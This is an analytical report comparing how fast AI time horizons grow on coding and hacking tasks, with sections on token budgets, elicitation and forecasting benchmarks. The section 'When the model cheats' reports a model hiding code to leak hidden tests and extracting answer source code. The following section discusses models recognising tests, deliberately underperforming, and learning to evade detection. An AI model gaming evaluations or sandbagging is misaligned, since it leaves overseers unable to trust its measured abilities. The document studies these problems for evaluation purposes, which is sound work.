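Researchers have timed skilled people on both coding and hacking tasks, so AI progress in the two can be measured in the same unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. This makes them the best pair for testing whether one AI capability is growing faster than another. The question became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model so capable at hacking that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

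Four sources have published doubling times. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, covers hacking. Lyptus Research, a small non-profit in Sydney, published a cyber study in April 2026, and Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. Peters (2025) made an earlier estimate as a hobby project in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*.

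| Source | Doubling time | Success rate | Period | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 196 days (6.5 months) | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 228 tasks, mostly software |
| METR | 131 days (4.3 months) | 50% | Since 2023 | Same |
| METR | 89 days (2.9 months) | 50% | Since 2024 | Same |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | 4.2 months (4.0 with Mythos Preview) | 80% | Since late 2024 | METR's tasks |
| Peters | About 5 months | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | 552 tasks, five cyber benchmarks |
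| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | AISI's narrow cyber suite |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 80% | Since late 2024 | Same |
| Lyptus | 9.8 months | 50% | Since 2019 | 291 tasks, seven cyber benchmarks |
| Lyptus | 5.7 months | 50% | Since 2024 | Same |

### The coding trend and its starting date

METR's doubling time gets shorter the later the trend starts, from 196 days to 89. Progress may have sped up, but the shorter periods also contain fewer models. Which figure to use depends on the purpose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI's effect on the pace of AI research, uses the 131-day doubling time measured since 2023 because that period better matches the time researchers have had frontier systems.

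The figures also depend on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

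For the period since 2023, the old suite gives a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gives 131. The two fits use mostly the same models, but the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If revising part of a suite can change the doubling time by 34 days, a comparison between two suites with different tasks can hardly be more precise than that.

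The recent figures are also slightly too short, because METR published them before it corrected the fitting mistake mentioned in Section 3.

### AISI's cyber study

Each task in AISI's narrow suite is a self-contained hacking problem in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks call for skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but they cover only some of what a real attack requires. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates of the time needed, which could be too high or too low.

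The study reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This is a low limit, as AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its longer exercises. AISI keeps the cap because recent models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap also makes results comparable over time, but those results understate what the models can do.

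In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The November estimate was probably slower because it covered a longer period that began with slower progress. Three months of new models can't easily explain the difference. At 8 months per doubling, the horizon would have doubled 1.5 times in the year to November 2025. An average of 4.7 months over the 15 months to February 2026 requires 3.2 doublings, so 1.7 of them would have had to occur in the last three months.

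To check whether any single model determined the February result, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This range shows the effect of the choice of models but not of tasks, and it is not a confidence interval. Only six tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for those.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. In an earlier AISI test, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

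### Lyptus's cyber study

Lyptus used METR's method on seven cyber benchmarks, which range from short terminal commands to competition challenges and weaknesses in real software. Ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the task time estimates. Lyptus fitted two exponential trends to the models' 50% horizons, one for models since 2019 and one for those since 2024.

The two newest frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, almost two doublings longer, so the model looks considerably weaker at hacking than at software work.

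Much of that gap may come from the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. Lyptus concludes that it is probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

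The 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the tasks that Lyptus tested. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, gives the length of the longest task as 6.8 hours. It also states that Lyptus gave the larger budget only to runs that had failed, so the models got a second chance as well as more tokens.

A rough estimate of the effect of a second attempt assumes that a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds, that the attempts are independent, and that success falls with task length at the rate METR found on its own tasks. The horizon then moves to the length at which a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time, because two such attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success. This lengthens the horizon by 1.5 doublings, to about 8.6 hours, with no increase in the budget. The true effect is smaller because real attempts are not independent,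 and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Even so, some of the rise to 10.5 hours is probably unrelated to tokens.

The two cyber studies agree fairly well on another measure, how many months open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail the best closed ones. This lag does not depend on how either group timed its human experts. Lyptus estimates 5.7 months for the Chinese model GLM-5. In July 2026, AISI compared models on 70 of its tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

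### Why Peters found a six-minute horizon

Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes on hacking tasks, about a tenth of the horizon METR had reported for software. But his doubling time of about five months was similar to METR's estimate of seven months at the time, and to the 5.7 months Lyptus later found for recent models.

The horizon is probably low mainly because Peters based task lengths on the times of very fast teams. For CyBench, a set of challenges from international hacking competitions, he used the time of the first team to solve each challenge. Such teams are among the fastest in the world, and their members can work in parallel. With help from an AI model, he then used these times as reference points to estimate the lengths of other competition tasks. METR, by contrast, timed individual professionals who were new to the task. In a discussion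 of his post, Peters agreed that using such fast teams could explain much of the gap.

As Section 3 explained, a constant difference in people's speed changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If elite teams are ten times as fast as ordinary professionals, the horizons differ by 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at Peters's rate. The choice of human experts can therefore shift an estimate of how far AI has come in hacking by more than a year. Petrov and Volkov also calculated a cyber horizon from competition data, but their reference group was the top 1% of teams, so it cannot be compared directly with a horizon based on ordinary professionals.

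Lyptus's result supports this explanation. At a doubling every five months, Peters's six minutes would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured about three hours. Peters's grant-funded work led to the formation of Lyptus, and the two studies share five benchmarks. The new study replaced his estimates of how long tasks take humans with ones that professionals had calibrated, but it also changed other things. The original study gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command), and Peters had planned repeated runs and harder, more realistic tasks for the follow-up. The tenfold difference therefore can't all be attributed to the new time estimates.

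The two sets of times also differ by more than a constant factor:

| Benchmark | Human times used by Peters | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| CyBench (international competitions) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

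The figures for Lyptus come from the unsigned summary, and Lyptus used fewer tasks, so selection may explain some of the difference. But the longest tasks became shorter and the shortest became longer, and narrowing the range of task lengths in this way makes progress look slower. This may partly explain why Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, while Peters found about five months.

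### Does cyber outpace coding?

The closest comparison uses two estimates by AISI, one for its own cyber suite and one for METR's software data. Both use an 80% success rate and start in late 2024, and neither includes Mythos Preview. Cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months and software time horizons every 4.2 months. Software horizons therefore grew slightly faster, at 2.9 doublings a year compared with 2.6 for cyber.

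This difference is too small to show that software skill is growing faster than cyber skill. AISI's range for the cyber doubling time, 4.1 to 5.0 months, includes the software figure. At the two measured rates, software would take more than three years to complete one more doubling than cyber, and the data cover about a year and a half. A single METR horizon is often uncertain by one doubling in either direction.

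*Think Fast* (2026) used one method for all fields to measure time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across task categories, a factor of 1.6. The researchers call this variation noisy because several categories contain few benchmarks. AISI's figures for cyber and software differ by a factor of only 1.1.

Other pairs of estimates give different answers. In mid-2025, comparing Peters's five-month doubling time with METR's seven months would have suggested that cyber was growing faster. In April 2026, comparing Lyptus's 5.7-month doubling time since 2024 with METR's 2.9 months would have suggested that coding was growing twice as fast as cyber. The second pair uses the same success rate and starting year, but different tasks, token budgets and human experts. Token budgets alone can change a trend, as Section 6 explains.

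Trends since 2019 are the least suitable for this comparison, because the earliest models can do almost nothing. Lyptus gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds on cyber tasks, and METR gives it 2 seconds on software tasks. Extending Peters's cyber trend line back to GPT-2 gives about 0.03 seconds. The 15-fold gap between hacking and programming and the 900-fold gap between the two cyber estimates are implausible as differences in skill. They come from how each group timed or estimated its shortest tasks.

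The starting horizon has a large effect on the slope. Lyptus's horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex in a little over six years, which is one doubling every 8.8 months between those two points. If GPT-2 had started at METR's 2 seconds, the horizon would have doubled every 6 months, close to METR's 6.5.

The overlap between the task sets also complicates the comparison. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the original 170 tasks in METR's suite as software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, so the suite does not measure coding alone. AISI describes software engineering as related to cyber but broader.

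Overlap between the tasks brings the two doubling times only moderately closer together. Suppose that a quarter of METR's tasks were hacking tasks, that growth on them matched AISI's cyber figure, and that METR's rate were a weighted average of the rates for hacking and other tasks. The rate for the other three quarters would then be 2.96 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months instead of 4.2. The skills themselves also overlap, whatever tasks are chosen, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding code. Peters adds that the same forces, including larger models and longer reasoning before an answer, probably drive both trends. If so, one would expect similar doubling times.

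On this evidence, cyber and coding horizons grew at about the same pace from late 2024 to early 2026. This result is about task length, and it extends to underlying ability only if the time humans need rises with difficulty in the same way in both fields.

### What saturation hides

The measurements stop being informative around spring 2026, so these findings don't rule out that cyber skill has pulled ahead since then.

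In AISI's suite, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The longest task takes people 12 hours, so these results don't establish the length at which either model would start to fail. A perfect record on six tasks is also not strong evidence that a model reliably solves long tasks. If the six are a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that succeeds on 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving them all. More attempts at the same six tasks would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the small number of different tasks.

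The public benchmarks are also running out of room to measure further gains. In late 2025, Peters noted that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of the CyBench challenges in its test set on the first attempt. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known weaknesses in web applications, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 80%, up from 40% for GPT-5 a few months earlier. Lyptus's suite includes both benchmarks.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many connected steps. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about twenty hours to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that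 large more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The ranges still distinguish between models that the narrow suite cannot separate. By August 2026, the strongest closed models were completing "The Last Ones" six or seven times in ten. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But AISI does not calculate time horizons from its ranges, because it has only two. The average number of completed steps does not provide a growth rate comparable with coding either, because the steps differ in difficulty and no coding test has matching steps.

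Software has the same problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when AI agents will complete tasks that take people a week or a month, but its fit excludes models above METR's 16-hour limit. The fit can describe the trend before Mythos Preview, but it would miss a jump that began with that model.

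## How token budgets, tools and effort change a measured growth rate

A model's test score depends on both the model and how testers run it. Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts, extra training and the token budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. In the example from Section 5, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from two million to ten million.

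An elicitation-adjusted score estimates what a model would score in a better setup. The analyst has to name that setup, as in "10.5 hours with ten million tokens", rather than report "a true horizon of 10.5 hours", because a still better setup might raise the figure again.

### Adjusting a level and adjusting a growth rate

Correcting one score is a different task from correcting a growth rate. Let M be a model's measured time horizon and G the factor by which better elicitation would lengthen it, so that the adjusted horizon is H = G × M. Logarithms to base 2 turn this into a sum, counted in doublings:

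log₂ H = log₂ M + log₂ G

If the gap is G₀ at the start of a period and G₁ at the end, then over that period

adjusted doublings = measured doublings + log₂(G₁/G₀)

If better elicitation would let every model do three times as much, G₁ equals G₀, so the last term is zero and the doubling time is correct, as it is with the constant differences in human speed in Section 3. Measured growth is too slow if the gap widens over time and too fast if it narrows.

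A poor setup leaves the measured growth rate unchanged only if it reduces each model's horizon by the same factor, rather than by the same number of hours. Suppose it lowers two models' horizons by one hour each, so that they measure 1 and 3 hours. Their adjusted horizons are 2 and 4 hours, which are one doubling apart, but the measured horizons are 1.6 doublings apart.

### A worked example

Lyptus Research's cyber study, as The Decoder describes it, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, which gives 4.2 doublings in 24 months. If the two-million-token budget did not limit the models at the start of the period, because they could not have used more tokens, but shortened the newest model's horizon by a factor of 3.4 (10.5 divided by 3.1), correcting for it would add log₂ 3.4, or 1.8 doublings. The total would then be 6.0 doublings in 24 months, or one every 4.0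 months.

The factor of 3.4 is probably too high for the larger budget alone, because it includes the effect of second attempts. Section 5 roughly estimates that second attempts alone could lengthen the horizon to about 8.6 hours if attempts are independent. The larger budget would then explain only the rise from 8.6 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 1.2, and the adjusted doubling time would be 5.3 months. Real attempts are not independent, so the factor due to the budget is probably between 1.2 and 3.4.

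The starting gap of 1 is also an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the gap at each end of the period.

| Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Doublings added | Doublings in 24 months | Adjusted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.7 months |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 months |
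| 2 | 1 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 months |

The last row describes testers who ran old models carelessly and new ones well. Part of the measured growth then comes from better testing.

### Elicitation gains in units of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser. To compare gains on different tests, they expressed each gain as an equivalent amount of computing power.

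Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues include Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. They took their data from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single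 estimate.

They observed that asking a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more, and that many techniques worked only once models were large enough. If that holds generally, the elicitation gap widens as models grow, and testers who keep an old setup will underestimate progress. The gains also differed by skill. Combining carefully cleaned training data with majority voting (submitting the model's most common answer) matched the gain from more than 2,000 times the compute on two mathematics tests, compared with more than 6 times on two broader science tests.

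Compute-equivalent gains are less comparable across skills than they seem. Suppose a technique adds 6 points in each of two skills, and doubling the training compute adds 3 points in the first but only 1 in the second. The technique then matches two doublings in the first skill, a gain of 4x, and six doublings in the second, a gain of 64x. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the technique is strong or that extra training compute improves that skill only slightly.

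### Is the gap growing?

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggests that token budgets affect the measured growth rate of hacking ability. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, each ran part of their private task sets on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a tool that condensed the earlier part of each run so that the model could keep track of it. All the models gained from larger budgets, but newer ones gained more, and recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks.

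AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, that rise equals about 3.5 doublings of the time horizon. The example is illustrative, not an average, but it supports the view that more tokens help even within a single attempt. AISI also warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

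The same pattern appears on AISI's cyber ranges. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. This fixed-budget comparison shows progress between models but leaves out whatever the newer models gain from longer runs.

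A later chart from AISI has the opposite problem. AISI ran the newest models up to 100 million tokens but ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million. The gap between the ends of the lines therefore reflects the newer models' tenfold larger budget as well as their greater skill. The chart shows results at every budget, so readers can still compare the models fairly at 10 million tokens.

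Preventing a model from reasoning in writing changes the growth rate even more. *Think Fast* reports that the horizons of models that answer without written reasoning doubled every 373 days, compared with 196 days for METR's agents, which can reason in writing and use tools. At these rates, the gap between the two setups widens by about 0.9 doublings a year. The task sets differ, so written reasoning and tools may not explain the whole difference in growth rates.

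AISI notes that METR's results suggest that gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software engineering tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR misses much of the practical improvement in late 2025 because it came from harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and manage its steps, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A commenter on that essay, apparently speaking for METR, pointed out that METR had tested both programs. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither did better than METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, gets the result and repeats. This answers the charge that the harness makes these two models' horizons too low. Claude Code may still help in ways that METR's tasks don't capture,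 such as working alongside a person.

The effect of a larger budget also varies within security work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more money and tokens raised success on CyBench but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a set of defensive investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score on BOTS v1 at lower cost than some other models. The BOTS v1 result calls for caution because models could answer some of the public questions without any tools, perhaps from memory, and a larger budget adds little on such questions.

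Near the top of a benchmark, the effect of a larger budget can look small even when it removes most of the remaining failures. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested whether models can break ciphers. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, its successes in the easier tier rose by 10 percentage points, from 42 to 47 out of 49, and its failures fell from 7 to 2. The researchers think the model gained from having more time to build and run attacks, not from new skill at cryptanalysis.

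### What to hold constant

An analyst comparing models from different years has to decide what to hold constant. There are five possible rules for this, and each produces a growth rate with a different meaning.

| Rule | What it holds constant | What the growth rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget for all models | Tokens per task | Progress with a given amount of text |
| Budget raised until scores level off | The benefit of spending more, at about zero | Progress in best performance with given tools |
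| Best known setup | The aim of getting the highest score | Progress in models and in testing methods together |
| Equal cost | Money per task | Progress in what a dollar buys |
| Equal cost to a human | Money per task, relative to what a person would charge | Progress in the work AI can do for the price of human labour |

AISI uses a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens for its narrow cyber tasks. Newer models gain more from higher limits, so the cap hides more of their capability than it does for older models, and the measured growth rate understates how fast capabilities are growing.

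Raising the budget until scores level off avoids this, but scores may never level off. AISI's range results had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Each equal gain in success requires twice as many tokens as the last, so the final few points can use more tokens than all the others combined.

METR comes close to following the "best known setup" rule. For each new model, its researchers choose a harness using a small set of development tasks, fix failures unrelated to skill, run the main test, and then check whether the model had enough tokens. The quality of the search for a good setup can differ between models and testers. Methods also improve over time, so old scores gradually become too low unless someone repeats the tests.

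Comparing models at equal cost is useful to a buyer. Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. Price changes complicate growth rates measured in dollars. If the price of a token halves in a year, the same budget buys twice as many tokens, so some of the measured progress comes from the lower price.

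If the budget is set to match the cost of a human doing the task, longer tasks get larger budgets. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, a three-hour task would get $300. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so this rule would allow more than five times the spending of AISI's most expensive run.

The best way to compare two skills is to raise the budget until scores level off in both. If that is too expensive, the next best is to set each task's budget to what it would cost to have a human do it. This gives a four-hour hacking task and a four-hour coding task the same allowance, provided the analyst uses one wage for both. A fixed token cap is the least suitable because it underestimates ability more in a skill that rewards long exploration than in one that doesn't, as the results for CyBench and BOTS v1 suggest.

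Testers can make such comparisons more cheaply by running each model once with a large budget and then calculating what it would have scored if stopped earlier. *Beyond Success Rate* does this with a cap of $0.80 per task on BOTS v1. The method compares each run with itself, so it avoids the extra attempts that complicate Lyptus's result. It can't show whether a model told it had a small budget would have worked differently.

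### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a time horizon (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness. METR considers it cheating to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

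| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is nearly seven working weeks. That is 4.6 doublings above the lowest estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, so depending on one scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol shows either no growth in the following months or more than four doublings.

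None of the three rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes the score too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding weaknesses in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and it biases the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

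METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so cheating is partly a matter of elicitation. A clearer prompt might turn some cheating attempts into honest successes or failures. To compare skills, testers in both fields would also have to use the same rule for cheating. That may be harder in hacking, where the task is to break into a system and an unintended route can look like a legitimate solution.

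METR did not call any of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. Because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, an analyst can't use it as independent evidence about the trend.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also perform differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might try harder than in ordinary use, look for ways to satisfy the scoring program, or deliberately do worse. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report that the model held back.

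If a model deliberately underperformed, a larger budget wouldn't close the gap between its measured and actual ability, because the model wouldn't use the extra budget to succeed. Measured growth would be too slow if newer models recognised tests more often and held back more as a result, and too fast if they used that awareness to exploit the scoring. No one has yet measured which effect is larger, so a numerical correction would be a guess.

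Testers can look for signs in the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on test scores, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about elicitation and expected capabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR finds it encouraging that OpenAI avoids training models on how this reasoning looks, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. It also warns that if later models show less misbehavior, they may have learned to evade detection, and that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out.

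### Unequal effort between fields

Testers put far more effort into some skills than others, and hacking gets a lot because governments and companies worry about the damage. For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested the model without the cyber protections that OpenAI applies at release, and used a purpose-built benchmark on which models must find unknown flaws in real systems. By contrast, for several of the other fields in its 2025 comparison, METR used published scores from testers who had each chosen their own setup. ForecastBench, a test of predictions about world events, has separate leaderboards for models with and without added tools (see Section 7).

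Unequal effort can make two skills that grow at the same rate appear to grow at different rates. Suppose the horizons for both skills double every six months, which is four doublings in two years. During those two years, better tools and larger budgets lengthen the first skill's measured horizon by a further factor of 4, while testers leave the setup for the second skill unchanged. The first skill now shows six doublings, one every four months, and appears to grow 50% faster than the second.

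A fixed cap can also distort a comparison in the other direction. In Section 5, AISI's cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the 2.5-million-token cap, and METR's software horizons doubled every 4.2 months. Over the 15 months to February 2026, the difference amounts to only 0.4 doublings. If the hidden gap in cyber had widened by a factor of 1.3 in that time while the gap in software stayed constant, the two skills would have grown equally fast. A change of that size is plausible, given how much more the newer models gained from larger budgets in AISI's tests.

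The most direct check is to rerun an older model in the newest setup. If its horizon lengthens by the same factor as the new model's, the old growth rate still holds. If the new model gains more, the difference in doublings is the correction to add. Testers need to do this in both fields before the older models become unavailable.

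## Measured growth in foresight

Foresight, the ability to predict what will happen, covers two skills that researchers test in different ways. One is forecasting world events, such as putting a probability on an election result or an interest-rate cut. The other is predicting the consequences of one's own actions, such as knowing that a script will delete files the user still needs. Most repeated measurements of AI systems cover world events, although the worry about accidents in Section 1 is about the consequences of a system's own actions.

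### The Brier score and its unknown floor

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts as the mean of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that don't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.163. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and perfect foresight gives 0.

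Forecasters get the best (lowest) Brier score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, one who says 60% can expect 0.22, and one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

No forecaster can expect to score better than 0.21 on such events. In general, the lowest expected score, or floor, for an event with true probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.01 at 99%. The floor for a whole test is the average of the floors for its questions. This average is unknown because the true probabilities are unknown.

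The floor affects how large an improvement looks. The best AI score on ForecastBench, the main forecasting benchmark, fell from 0.117 for an October 2024 model to 0.102 a year later. The table shows the share of avoidable error this removed under three possible floors. Superforecasters score about 0.086 on this scale, so even a floor of 0.08 is possible.

| Floor | Avoidable error, October 2024 | Avoidable error, October 2025 | Share removed |
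|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.102 | 13% |
| 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.042 | 26% |
| 0.08 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 41% |

People disagree about how close the best forecasters are to the floor. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study of sports results and film earnings, in which prediction markets (where the prices of bets serve as probabilities) beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. This could mean that little predictable variation remained. The post argues in response that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests uncertain. Sports markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat it by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. The floor therefore depends heavily on the type of question. The post estimates a chance of about 70% that AI systems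 will go far beyond the best humans.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a benchmark in which the Forecasting Research Institute puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen a year from now). The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (for example, whether a conflict will cause a given number of casualties). The institute scores the two types separately and gives them equal weight.

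The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and newer models answer different ones. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Plain Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier questions, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's squared error.

For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from the institute's published data and code. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

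Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates the skill of each forecaster and the difficulty of each question together. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an AI model, M, scores 0.15. On a later set, M scores 0.12 and a new model, N, scores 0.08. If M's skill has not changed, the later questions are easier by 0.03, and the superforecasters would have scored about 0.07 on them, which puts N 0.01 behind them. This assumes M is equally good on both sets, but a model's knowledge of the world goes out of date. The institute drops models from the estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data, so comparing 2024 with 2026 requires a chain of several models, each of which adds some error.

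Dominus reports that the institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true order it knew. Rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

Since March 2026, the institute has published the results as a Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

Adding C, the average difficulty of the questions in the pool, brings the adjusted score back to the size of an ordinary Brier score. In August 2026, C was 0.0769 for market questions. The superforecasters' index was therefore 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. Perfect foresight gives an index of 100, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

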